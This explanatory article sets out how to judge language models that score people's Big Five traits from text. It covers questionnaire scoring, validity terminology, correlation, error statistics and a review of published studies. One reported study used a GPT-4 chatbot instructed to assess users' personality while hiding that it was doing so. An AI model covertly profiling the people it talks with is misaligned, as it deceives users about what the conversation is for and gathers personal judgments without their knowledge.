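# Judging language models as personality measures: correlation with self-report, error metrics and agreement statistics

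## What it means for a language model to measure personality

A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, measures personality by scoring a person's traits from something the person wrote or said. A researcher gives the model an interview transcript or an essay and prompts it for a score on each trait. Psychologists have long obtained such scores from questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves, so researchers usually test the model by comparing its scores with the person's own questionnaire scores. They summarize the match with a correlation, an average error, or the agreement on categories such as low, moderate and high. These statistics measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

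### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most of these studies score the Big Five, five broad traits on which everyone falls somewhere between two poles. The scheme grew out of the idea that everyday language has words for all the important differences between people. When researchers collected ratings of people on many such words, the ratings fell into five groups. *Eine kurze Skala zur Messung der fünf Dimensionen der Persönlichkeit* (Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues, 2013) describes these groups by their poles. Extraverts are sociable, active, talkative and assertive, while introverts are quiet and withdrawn. Agreeable people trust others, cooperate and give way, and people low on the trait are cool, critical and suspicious. Conscientious people are persistent, disciplined and dependable rather than careless. People high in neuroticism tend to be nervous, anxious, insecure and low in mood.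 Those high in openness are curious, imaginative and interested in art, while those low in it lean towards fixed views.

A questionnaire turns answers into trait scores by simple arithmetic. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire statements, includes a 50-item form, the IPIP-50, with ten statements for each trait. People rate each statement from 1, "very inaccurate", to 5, "very accurate". Agreeing with "Am the life of the party" indicates extraversion, so the answer is used as the score. Agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" indicates low extraversion, so the scorer reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6, which turns a 2 into a 4. Someone who marks 4 for the first statement and 2 for the second therefore scores 4 points on each. Under the IPIP instructions, the scorer then adds the ten values for each trait, giving a total between 10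 and 50. Many researchers instead divide that total by the number of items, which puts the trait score back on the 1-to-5 scale of the answers.

Reversed items guard against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Soto and John point out in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* that this tendency cancels out on a scale with equal numbers of normal and reversed items. Suppose someone marks 4 for everything. On a balanced scale, half the answers stay at 4, half become 2, and the average is 3, the midpoint. The openness scale of the original Big Five Inventory (BFI) has eight normal items and only two reversed ones, so the same person would average 3.6 and look somewhat open-minded just for agreeing a lot.

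The direction of scoring matters for whole traits too, because inventories name traits differently and sometimes score them in opposite directions. Soto and John relabel neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". The IPIP-50 scores emotional stability, which is the reverse of neuroticism. A researcher who asks a model for neuroticism and compares its answers with IPIP-50 totals has to reverse one set of scores first, or an accurate model will appear to rank people in the opposite order.

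Inventories also differ in length. The original BFI has 44 items and takes five to ten minutes. The BFI-2, which Soto and John published in 2017, has 60 items, twelve per trait. It divides each trait into three narrower facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. The BFI-10 has only two items per trait, one for each pole, and Rammstedt and colleagues report that people finish it in about 80 seconds. Its designers chose each pair of items to cover as much of the trait as possible, accepting that the two would correlate only moderately with each other.

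The BFI-10's brevity makes its scores less precise. When Rammstedt and colleagues gave it to 338 people in Germany twice, six to ten weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at .56 on average, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same relative place. In an earlier sample of students, the correlation was .73. The scores are also coarse, because each trait score is the average of two answers from 1 to 5 and can take only nine values. Changing one answer by one point moves the trait score by half a point, compared with a twelfth of a point on the BFI-2. A half-point difference between a model's score and a BFI-10 score may therefore reflect only a one-point change in a single answer.

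### How a study runs

The basic study collects text and questionnaire answers from every participant. Researchers might interview people, ask them to write an essay or collect their social media posts, and have the same people fill in the BFI-2 or a related questionnaire. They score the questionnaire in the usual way to get the self-report score, which they don't show the model.

Next, the researchers write a prompt, the instruction given to the model with the text. A plain prompt defines the five traits, states the scale and asks for one number per trait. Another kind contains the questionnaire and asks the model to answer each statement as the person would. The researchers then score the answers as usual, including reversing the scores where the questionnaire requires it. Prompting is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples and the model has not been trained on the task.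 The alternative is fine-tuning, in which researchers train the model further on texts paired with the writers' self-report scores, then test it on texts by other people.

The model returns a score for each trait, such as 3.5 for extraversion. Once it has scored everybody, the researchers have two sets of scores for each trait, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, and they spend the rest of the study comparing them. The instrument is the model together with its prompt and settings. Strictly speaking, a new version of the model or a reworded prompt makes a different instrument, and its results need checking again.

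### Reliability

Psychologists ask whether an instrument gives consistent results before they ask whether it measures the right thing. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) broadly defines reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. That definition does not specify what counts as a replication. For a language model, it could mean running the same prompt on the same transcript again, rewording the prompt, switching to another model, or interviewing the same person a second time. A model might return identical scores on every rerun of one transcript but quite different scores for an interview with the same person a week later, so calling the scores reliable means little unless researchers state what they repeated.

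Inconsistent scores limit how well an instrument can agree with any other measure, but consistency alone does not make an instrument useful. A program that gave every transcript a score of 3 would be perfectly repeatable but could not distinguish between people.

### Validity and its kinds

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the usual authority on validity, treat it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Calling a test valid therefore requires specifying the interpretation and use. For example, conscientiousness scores from a language model might be good enough to compare the averages of two large groups but far too rough to justify turning down a job applicant. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes the *Standards* jointly with the American Psychological Association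 (APA) and a body for specialists in educational testing, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition dates from 2014 (AERA, APA and NCME, *Open Access Files*), and AERA has announced the committee that will revise it (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

The *Standards* therefore describe one validity with several kinds of evidence for it. Most papers on language models still call each kind of evidence a separate validity, using names that go back to two articles from the 1950s.

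*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the criterion-oriented study, in which an investigator interested in some criterion gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people and computes a correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is measured later and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time. In the paper's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The paper is mainly about attributes such as anxiety-proneness, for which the investigator has no measure that is beyond question. To show that a test measures such an attribute, the investigator has to build a case for construct validity from many results: which other measures the test correlates with, which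 groups differ on it, and which correlations are negligible when a rival explanation would have made them large.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines convergent validity as agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. It places reliability and validity on a continuum, where reliability is tested by comparing methods as similar as possible and validity by comparing methods as different as possible. Comparing two runs of one prompt is near the reliability end. Comparing a model's reading of an interview with the same person's questionnaire is much nearer the validity end, but not at it, because people may describe themselves in an interview much as they do on a form.

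Campbell and Fiske also argued for discriminant validity, because a measure can fail by correlating too highly with measures of other traits. To check for this, a researcher must measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate every correlation among the scores. The model's extraversion scores should correlate more strongly with self-reported extraversion than with either self-reported openness or the model's own openness scores. The second comparison is the harder test, because scores from one method tend to resemble each other whatever the trait. Campbell and Fiske reprinted a 1934 data set in which schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and for honesty correlated at .74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Presumably the children were largely recording whom they liked. A model's scores could show the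 same pattern if they all reflected one overall impression of the speaker, and a study that reports only the correlations between matching traits would not reveal it.

### Why "criterion validity" is a loose name

Many language-model papers call the correlation between a model's scores and self-report "criterion validity". This usage has a precedent in Cronbach and Meehl's concurrent validity, which included cases where an investigator proposes one test as a substitute for another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation. A researcher who hopes to replace a questionnaire with a model is in much the same position.

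But using a questionnaire as the criterion assumes that it adequately defines the trait, and few psychologists would define extraversion as the sum of two BFI-10 items. In the *Standards*, a criterion is an attribute or outcome that is operationally distinct from the test, such as job performance, while agreement between two measures of the same construct is convergent evidence. A model's extraversion score and a questionnaire's are both meant to measure the same construct, so "convergent validity" is the more exact term.

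Calling self-report the "criterion" affects how people read a disappointing result, because every disagreement then counts as the model's error. Cronbach and Meehl doubted that this is always justified. They imagined checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, and then learning that the psychiatrist had called an easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. In that case, the criterion is no better than the test. They wrote that when two supposed measures of one construct disagree, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the first measure, the second or the idea of the construct. The same warning applies to comparing a language model with self-report, because self-report has known faults.

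The first standard for a measure does not have to remain the standard. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly matched what felt hot and cold. It then proved more regular than touch and fitted into a physical theory, so people stopped using touch to correct it. A language model could in principle replace the questionnaire as the standard in the same way, but it would need the same kind of evidence, which a high correlation with self-report does not provide.

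### When the model is the subject

A separate line of research uses the same vocabulary but has language models fill in questionnaires about themselves. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality inventories to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They tested convergent validity by correlating a 300-item inventory with the 44-item BFI, and criterion validity with 11 tests of related constructs. The evidence for reliability and validity was stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Later studies found that such scores can differ from the models' behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical chatbot habits and gave them to 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama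 4 Maverick, 30 times each. The answers formed five very consistent scales, but on average the scores correlated at only .09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour in open-ended replies. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, studied eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models' trait rankings on the BFI-44 and the BFI-10 agreed at .77 on average, but rankings based on the probabilities the models assigned to various replies to everyday queries agreed with the two questionnaires at only .26 and .11. These findings don't settle whether a model can score people, because a model whose answers about itself are worthless might still score a person's traits well from a transcript.

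### Five people and two scorers

An invented example illustrates the choice of statistic. Five people fill in an extraversion questionnaire, and their self-report scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Two scorers, which could be language models, then rate the same people from interviews.

| Person | Self-report | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
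| 4 | 4 | 4.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Scorer A ranks the five people in the same order as the questionnaire, but gives even the most introverted person a 4. Scorer B gives everyone the midpoint of the scale, so it is always within two points of a person's own score. Which is the better measure of personality?

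## Correlation with people's own questionnaire scores

Pearson's correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Most of the studies below report it first. By this measure, Scorer A is perfect and Scorer B gets no result.

### How r works

To compute r, take each person's distance from the average self-report score and multiply it by the same person's distance from the model's average. The product is positive if both scores lie on the same side of their averages and negative if they lie on opposite sides. Add up the products, then divide by a quantity that depends only on how widely each set of scores spreads:

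r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x is a person's self-report score, y is the model's score for that person, x̄ and ȳ are their averages across the sample, and Σ is the sum over everyone in the sample.

In the five-person example, the self-report average is 3, so the distances from it are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Scorer A's average is 4.5, which gives distances of −.5, −.25, 0, .25 and .5. Multiplying each person's two distances and adding the products gives 2.5. The squared distances add up to 10 for self-report and .625 for Scorer A, and the square root of 10 × .625 is also 2.5. Dividing the sum of the products by this square root gives r = 1.

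Scorer A gets this result despite giving the most introverted person a 4, because the formula uses only distances from the average. Adding a constant to every score moves the average by the same amount, so the distances don't change. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the top and bottom of the fraction ten times larger, so r again stays the same. Scorer A's scores are the self-report scores multiplied by .25, plus 3.75, which is the same kind of conversion as Celsius to Fahrenheit. Only multiplying by a negative number changes r, by reversing its sign.

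For Scorer B, every distance is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and r is undefined. If Scorer B raised only the most extraverted person's score, from 3 to 3.1, r would be .71. A high correlation therefore does not mean that a model separates people by realistic amounts, and measuring the size of its errors requires a separate statistic.

### What a correlation of .3 is worth

Many of the correlations in this field are near .3. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a model whose scores correlate at r with the questionnaire's has a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance of putting two randomly chosen people in the same order as the questionnaire does. That chance is 50% at r = 0, which is no better than guessing, 60% at r = .3, 67% at r = .5 and 86% at r = .9.

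The model's ordering of two people matches the questionnaire's more often when its scores for them are far apart. If it places one person a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average and the other a standard deviation below, then at r = .3 the questionnaire gives the same order about 67% of the time. An employer choosing between two such applicants would still be wrong in about one case out of three. The same correlation is more useful for large groups. Among thousands of people, those in the model's top tenth would score, on average, about one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire than those in its bottom tenth.

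Any r from a sample is also an estimate, and in a small sample it can be far from the true value. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true correlation in 95 of every 100 studies. The standard method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people, and converts both results back to r. An r of .3 from 1,000 people has an interval from .24 to .36. With 33 people, the interval is from −.05 to .58, which includes both no correlation and a fairly strong one. Halving the width requires about four times as many people.

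The correlation also depends on how much the participants differ from one another. If everyone in a sample is fairly extraverted, the differences between people are small but the model's errors stay as large as usual, so r falls. Statisticians call this restricted range. If the self-report scores in a sample spread only u times as widely as in the population, a population correlation of r shrinks to ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²), provided the relation is a straight line with even scatter. With half the usual spread, a correlation of .50 drops to .28, even with the same model and prompt. A sample with unusually many people at the extremes raises r. Correlations from two studies are therefore comparable only if their participants vary by similar amounts.

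### Facebook posts and chatbot conversations

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) was an early test of chat models. It used data from 1,000 adult Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item IPIP questionnaire between 2007 and 2012. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received each user's latest 200 status updates in batches of 20, with a short zero-shot prompt asking for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait. The ratings correlated with self-report at .27 on average for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, or .29 overall. GPT-4's correlations were slightly higher on every trait, but no single difference was statistically significant. Correlations rose with the number of posts, though most were close to their maximum well before the 200th post.

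GPT-4's ratings were further from self-report scores for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and further for women on extraversion. GPT-3.5's errors were larger for older users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller on agreeableness, while GPT-4 showed no such age differences. Yet Peters and Matz found no significant differences in r between the sexes or between age groups. These findings are compatible because a model that rated every man half a point too low would make larger errors for men without changing the correlation among men.

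Status updates contain only what people happened to post. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people in the United States chat with a GPT-4 bot for 15 turns and then fill in the BFI-2. They randomly assigned people to bots with different instructions. They told one bot to get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so, another only to get to know the user, and a third to be a helpful assistant, which is the standard instruction. GPT-4 then scored every transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

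The average correlation was .443 for the bot with the hidden assessment task, .218 for the bot that got acquainted with participants and .117 for the helpful assistant. A correlation of .443 means ordering about 65% of random pairs of people correctly, compared with 54% for .117. The scoring model and the questionnaire were the same for all three bots, and participants were randomly assigned to them, so differences in the conversations must have caused the gap. Telling half the participants to hold a natural conversation and the other half to use the bot however they liked made no significant difference. Each of the six combinations of bot and instructions had about 94 people, so the correlation for any one trait in any one group is uncertain by almost .2 either way.

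### Essays, tweets and Reddit posts

*On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, on two public collections of text, where it did no better than GPT-4 had on Facebook posts. The larger collection contains stream-of-consciousness essays that psychology students wrote in 20 minutes, mostly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, along with their scores on several different Big Five questionnaires. The correlations for 2,347 students ranged from .24 to .28. The other collection contains up to 100 tweets from each of 294 people who took the BFI-10. For this group, the correlation was .26 for neuroticism, .20 for conscientiousness and −.04 for openness.

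GPT-4o's openness ratings had a correlation of −.04 with the questionnaire scores of 294 people. This is indistinguishable from zero, so the ratings were no help in identifying who was more open. An accuracy score based on average error was still .76 out of 1 for the same ratings. GPT-4o's confidence was not a useful warning either. When Piastra and Catellani had it rate its confidence from 0 to 1, the average for openness on the tweets was .79, higher than for conscientiousness or neuroticism, where its ratings were somewhat informative. Adding trait descriptions or the items of the BFI to the prompt changed the results only slightly.

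Researchers can also train a separate program to predict traits from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent the meaning of a text. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, did this with about 935,000 Reddit posts from a collection of some 1,600 users with Big Five scores. The average squared error was 527 for the program trained on OpenAI embeddings and 766 for zero-shot GPT-4o. The trained program's error was therefore 31% lower, not 45% lower as they report. The 45% is how much higher the zero-shot error was.

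The result is weaker evidence for training than it looks. Maharjan and colleagues report no correlations between predictions and self-report, and squared error depends on the scale of the scores. Their prompt had GPT-4o rate posts from 1 to 5, while the questionnaire scores ran from 0 to 100, so part of its error may come from the conversion. They also treated each post as an independent case and don't mention keeping each user's posts together when they split the data into training and test sets. With roughly 600 posts per user, the training set probably included posts by nearly every test author. The program could then score well by linking an author's habits and topics to that author's scores, which would not help with someone whose posts were not in the training data.

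### A study of 33 people

The correlations in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) look impressive compared with most of these figures. The 33 participants each had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait, about topics such as a recent mistake or a task they had to finish that week. A second instance of the model read all the transcripts and scored the traits, and the participants then filled in the IPIP-50. The table compares these correlations with those from Facebook posts, essays and tweets, all obtained with the plain prompt.

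| Study and text | People | Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz, Facebook posts | 1,000 | GPT-3.5 | .28 | .22 | .29 | .30 | .26 |
| Peters and Matz, Facebook posts | 1,000 | GPT-4 | .33 | .26 | .32 | .32 | .29 |
| Piastra and Catellani, essays | 2,347 | GPT-4o | .27 | .26 | .28 | .24 | .28 |
| Piastra and Catellani, tweets | 294 | GPT-4o | −.04 | .20 | .13 | .09 | .26 |
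| Matšenas and colleagues, conversations | 33 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | .46 | .42 | .58 | .38 | .44 |

The highest correlations come from by far the smallest sample. For agreeableness, r = .38 converts to z = .40. With 33 people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√30 = .36, so the interval for z runs from .04 to .76, which converts back to about .04 to .64 for r. For extraversion, the interval runs from .30 to .77. The two intervals overlap too much to conclude that extraversion is easier to score than agreeableness. Matšenas and colleagues suggest that guided conversation may explain why their correlations exceed those from static text. That is plausible, given what happened when Peters, Cerf and Matz varied the chatbot's instructions, but four of the five intervals contain .29, the average correlation for Facebook posts.

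Matšenas and colleagues also claim that the conversation and the questionnaire gave "statistically equivalent" scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. They based this on paired t-tests, which average the differences between each person's two scores and give a p-value, the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the true average were zero. The p-values were below the customary threshold of .05 for agreeableness (.002) and extraversion (.036), and above it for conscientiousness (.084), neuroticism (.441) and openness (.485).

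A p-value above .05 means that the data don't rule out a difference of zero, but they may not rule out a large difference either. With 33 people, the average difference has to reach about .35 standard deviations of the individual differences to be significant. The p-value for conscientiousness implies a 95% interval from just below zero to about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove equivalence, because the fewer people a study tests, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the conscientiousness result "may reflect limited power rather than true equivalence".

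An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher states the largest average difference that would be too small to matter, say .3 standard deviations in either direction. The researcher then tests whether the true difference is reliably above −.3 and reliably below .3, and claims equivalence only if both tests succeed. The usual version checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. The published p-values imply that none of the three traits would pass with a limit of .3. With a limit of .5, openness and neuroticism would pass, but conscientiousness would fail. A study needs about 95 people to have an 80% chance of passing at .3 when the true difference is zero.

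Even a sound equivalence test on averages would not show that a model measures personality. Scorer B gives all five people a 3, which is also the average of their self-report scores, so a t-test finds no difference (p = 1). Scorer A orders everyone correctly but averages 1.5 points too high, so the test finds a significant difference (p = .047). In the real data, extraversion similarly had the highest correlation of the five traits but a significant difference in averages. The difference in averages also depends on how the researchers convert the scales. Gemini scored from 0 to 120, and they rescaled its scores to 100.

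### Diaries, streams of thought and the human benchmark

The strongest published case for zero-shot scoring comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March. They used two kinds of narrative from two samples: people saying whatever passed through their minds, and short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the narratives on the Big Five traits. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, more than 160 people took part, and the models answered personality questions as each person would. Wright and colleagues report that the models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks did, including ratings by people who know the person being rated and scores from machine-learning models built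 for the purpose.

Some models agreed with self-report more closely than others, and the average of all their scores agreed most closely. Averaging helps because each model makes some errors that the others do not share, and these partly cancel out. If k models each correlate r with self-report and m with one another, and their scores have the same variance, the average of their scores correlates r × √(k/(1 + (k − 1)m)) with self-report. For example, the average of seven models with r = .35 and m = .70 would correlate .41 with self-report. Averaging would add nothing if the models correlated perfectly with one another, and it cannot remove an error that all of them make.

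Wright and colleagues also found that the scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The University of Michigan lists these as emotions, stress, social behaviour, and whether someone had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. A model could agree with a questionnaire merely by picking up how people like to present themselves, but it is harder to explain predicting a diagnosis that way. The results for emotions and stress are less independent evidence, because someone who describes a dreadful day in a diary is likely to report stress on that day's survey too. A model could therefore predict the survey from the day's events without learning much about a lasting trait.

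Much the same team followed up on the diaries in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). They had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, score the diaries for five kinds of psychological problem, such as negative emotion and detachment from others. Each of the 108 participants had recorded about 15 diaries, each about a minute long, describing the day's most significant event. The averaged model scores correlated at .42 with people's own daily reports, with a range of .32 to .61 across the five domains. For comparison, they cite earlier analyses in which people's reports of their own problems correlated at .43 to .45 with reports by others, such as relatives, friends and clinicians.

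Even people who know someone well agree only moderately with that person's self-description, so a model with r = .4 should not count as a failure because it is far below 1. The human benchmark concerns psychological problems, though, and agreement on the Big Five may be higher or lower. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about .25 to .56 for a correlation of .42 from 108 people, so the true correlation could be well below the human figure. Showing that a model agrees with self-reports as well as a friend does would require an equivalence test with a stated margin, as it does for average scores.

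Friends and models also judge from different evidence. A friend has watched the person behave, while the model has only an account from the same person who fills in the questionnaire. Someone who wrongly thinks of themselves as shy may say so in both. The model would then agree with self-report more closely than a friend would, but be less accurate. The University of Michigan announced that AI may understand people better than close family and friends do, but it also acknowledged that the study did not compare the models' judgments with theirs. That comparison would require friends' ratings of the same participants.

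Ringwald and colleagues recruited a balance of people with and without a history of mental health treatment, and they drew on the same diary participants as the earlier study. This group probably varies more in neuroticism than the general population, which would raise the correlation for that trait.

### Does training a model help?

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods on the same large sample of open-ended responses in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They found that agreement with self-report rose as they used more sophisticated models and tailored them more closely to the task. Zero-shot scores agreed least with self-report and scores from fine-tuned models agreed most, although every method showed some validity.

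This contradicts Wright and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because they compared their results with benchmarks from studies of other people and texts. Zero-shot scoring could match those published figures and still do worse than a fine-tuned model on the same narratives. A comparison on identical text is better evidence on the narrower question of whether training helps. Peters and Matz's average correlation of .29 on Facebook posts was also below the .37 that earlier researchers had reached with a model trained on the same source. By contrast, *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did as well as a task-specific model, or better, on simulated interview answers from 685 people.

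Training also teaches a model how the questionnaire scores are distributed, an advantage that has little to do with reading personality better. In *From direct scoring to cue integration*, Yang and Li (2026) had 374 people at workplace training sessions in China look at a picture of numbered characters and explain aloud which one they most resembled at work, at home and among friends, and which they liked most and least. When a language model scored the traits directly, it ranked people usefully on some of them, especially extraversion, but its scores fitted the BFI-2 scale poorly. A second method, in which a language model sorted the evidence and a trained stage then turned it into scores, did better overall, notably on agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Its correlations averaged .264 in absolute value. Yang and Li don't attribute the improvement to the sorting alone, because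 direct scoring had no trained stage.

Correlations differ between studies by much more than training alone would explain, and the best-supported cause is the text being scored. With the same scoring model and questionnaire, changing the chatbot's instructions raised the average correlation from .117 to .443. Chawota and colleagues found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones because people supplied more information relevant to that trait. When they trained models to predict direct evaluations of the narratives instead of the writers' self-reports, the average correlation was .83. Since a model can reproduce judgments of a text this well, much of the shortfall against self-report must come from the difference between what people write in a few paragraphs and how they describe themselves on a form.

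The correlation also depends on the questionnaire. The same diary scores that correlated at .42 with daily self-reports correlated at only .28 with a questionnaire that Ringwald and colleagues had given at the start of the study. The daily reports covered the same weeks as the diaries and averaged out good and bad days, whereas participants completed the questionnaire only once. In Piastra and Catellani's work, the essays came with longer questionnaires and the tweets with the BFI-10, so we can't tell how much of the drop in r from essays to tweets was due to the text and how much to the questionnaire. An unreliable questionnaire lowers r regardless of the model, and researchers sometimes correct for this.

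The choice of model has had a smaller effect when researchers used the same text. On Facebook posts, the average correlation was .04 higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. A newer model also does not guarantee a higher correlation on different material. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, GPT-5 mini's correlations were only −.09 to .16, depending on the trait.

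Some models from 2026 have higher correlations, but on an easier task. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports on models that predicted people's Big Five scores from their other answers. When Gemma 4 had demographic facts, other psychological measures and the results of decision-making experiments, its uncorrected correlations ranged from .55 to .79 across the five traits and averaged .69. Without the other psychological measures, they ranged from .28 to .62 and averaged .52. With the fuller information, DeepSeek V4-Flash averaged .64, Qwen 3.5 Plus .67 and the older gpt-oss-120b .58. Here again, the information a model had mattered more than which model it was. Other questionnaire answers are much closer to a Big Five form than a diary is, so these figures do not apply to free text. No published test on free text yet seems to cover a model released in the second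 half of 2026.

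## Average error and the scale of the scores

Anyone who wants to treat a model's 4 as a 4 on the questionnaire needs to know how far apart the two scores usually are. Error statistics measure this distance directly, which correlation does not. However, a scorer with no information about the people being scored can still keep its errors small by giving everyone a score near the average.

### MAE, RMSE and the constant guess

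Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the model's scores and people's own scores. In the five-person example, Scorer A misses by 3, 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0 points, so its MAE is 7.5/5 = 1.5. Scorer B misses by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, for an MAE of 1.2.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses, and root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root. Squaring makes large misses count for more, so one miss of 2 points adds as much as four misses of 1 point. Scorer A has an MSE of 3.375 and an RMSE of 1.84, while Scorer B has an MSE of 2 and an RMSE of 1.41. By both measures, Scorer B, which gives everyone a 3, does better than Scorer A, which puts all five people in the right order.

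Scorer B always guesses 3, the average self-report score in the example, and no other constant guess has a lower MSE. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) shows that this MSE equals the variance of the observed scores, so the RMSE of the constant guess is the standard deviation of the self-report scores. A scorer's RMSE is hard to interpret without that standard deviation. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, the standard deviation was .63 for openness and 1.30 for conscientiousness, so an RMSE of .9 would be much worse than the constant guess for openness and much better for conscientiousness. For MAE, the best constant guess is the median, and its MAE is about .8 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed.

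R-squared builds the comparison into the statistic:

R² = 1 − MSE / variance of the self-report scores

R-squared is 1 for perfect scores, 0 for the constant guess and negative for anything worse. Scorer B gets 0 and Scorer A gets 1 − 3.375/2 = −.69. Despite its name, R-squared in this sense is not the square of r, which is 1 for Scorer A. The variance here uses a divisor of n, the number of people. Statistical software often uses n − 1, which changes the result slightly (*Representable but Unlearned*, 2026). If everyone has the same self-report score, R-squared is undefined.

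The constant guess uses the average questionnaire score of the people in the test, which a zero-shot model isn't given. A model's scores can therefore contain information even when its R-squared is negative.

### What the error is made of

Mean squared error splits exactly into a part for level, a part for spread and a part for correlation. Let d be the model's average minus the self-report average, s the standard deviation of the self-report scores and m that of the model's scores. With x for a person's self-report score and y for the model's, each error is

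y − x = d + (y − ȳ) − (x − x̄)

Now square this and average over everyone. The distances from the averages sum to zero, so every product involving d disappears except d² itself. The squared distances average to m² and s², and the product of the two distances averages to rms, by the definition of r. That leaves

MSE = d² + m² + s² − 2rms

Since m² + s² is the same as (m − s)² + 2ms, the result is

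MSE = d² + (m − s)² + 2ms(1 − r)

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Level: d² | 2.25 | 0 |
| Spread: (m − s)² | 1.125 | 2 |
| Correlation: 2ms(1 − r) | 0 | 0 |
| MSE | 3.375 | 2 |

All of Scorer A's error comes from level and spread, so a straight-line rescaling removes it. Multiplying each score by 4 and subtracting 15 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Scorer B's last entry is zero only because its scores have no spread, which leaves r undefined but makes the product of the distances zero. Rescaling can't help Scorer B, because any formula applied to five identical scores gives five identical scores.

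*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same split and uses it to explain a pattern in neural networks trained to predict numbers. On eight standard data sets, the correlation stopped improving while the squared error kept falling, because the network could still lower its error by adjusting the mean and spread of its predictions. A falling error during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting better at telling people apart.

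The same total can also be split in a way that shows how widely a model's scores ought to spread. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, use this version:

MSE = d² + (m − rs)² + (1 − r²)s²

Rescaling can remove the first two terms but not the third. The second term is zero when m = rs, so the spread that gives the lowest error is r times the questionnaire's spread. With r = .3, a model's scores should vary only 30% as much as people's own scores. The table compares that choice with scores that have exactly the questionnaire's mean and spread.

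| r | R² with the questionnaire's spread | R² with the lowest-error spread | RMSE reduction from the constant guess, at the lowest-error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | −.80 | .01 | 0.5% |
| .3 | −.40 | .09 | 4.6% |
| .5 | 0 | .25 | 13.4% |
| .7 | .40 | .49 | 28.6% |
| .9 | .80 | .81 | 56.4% |

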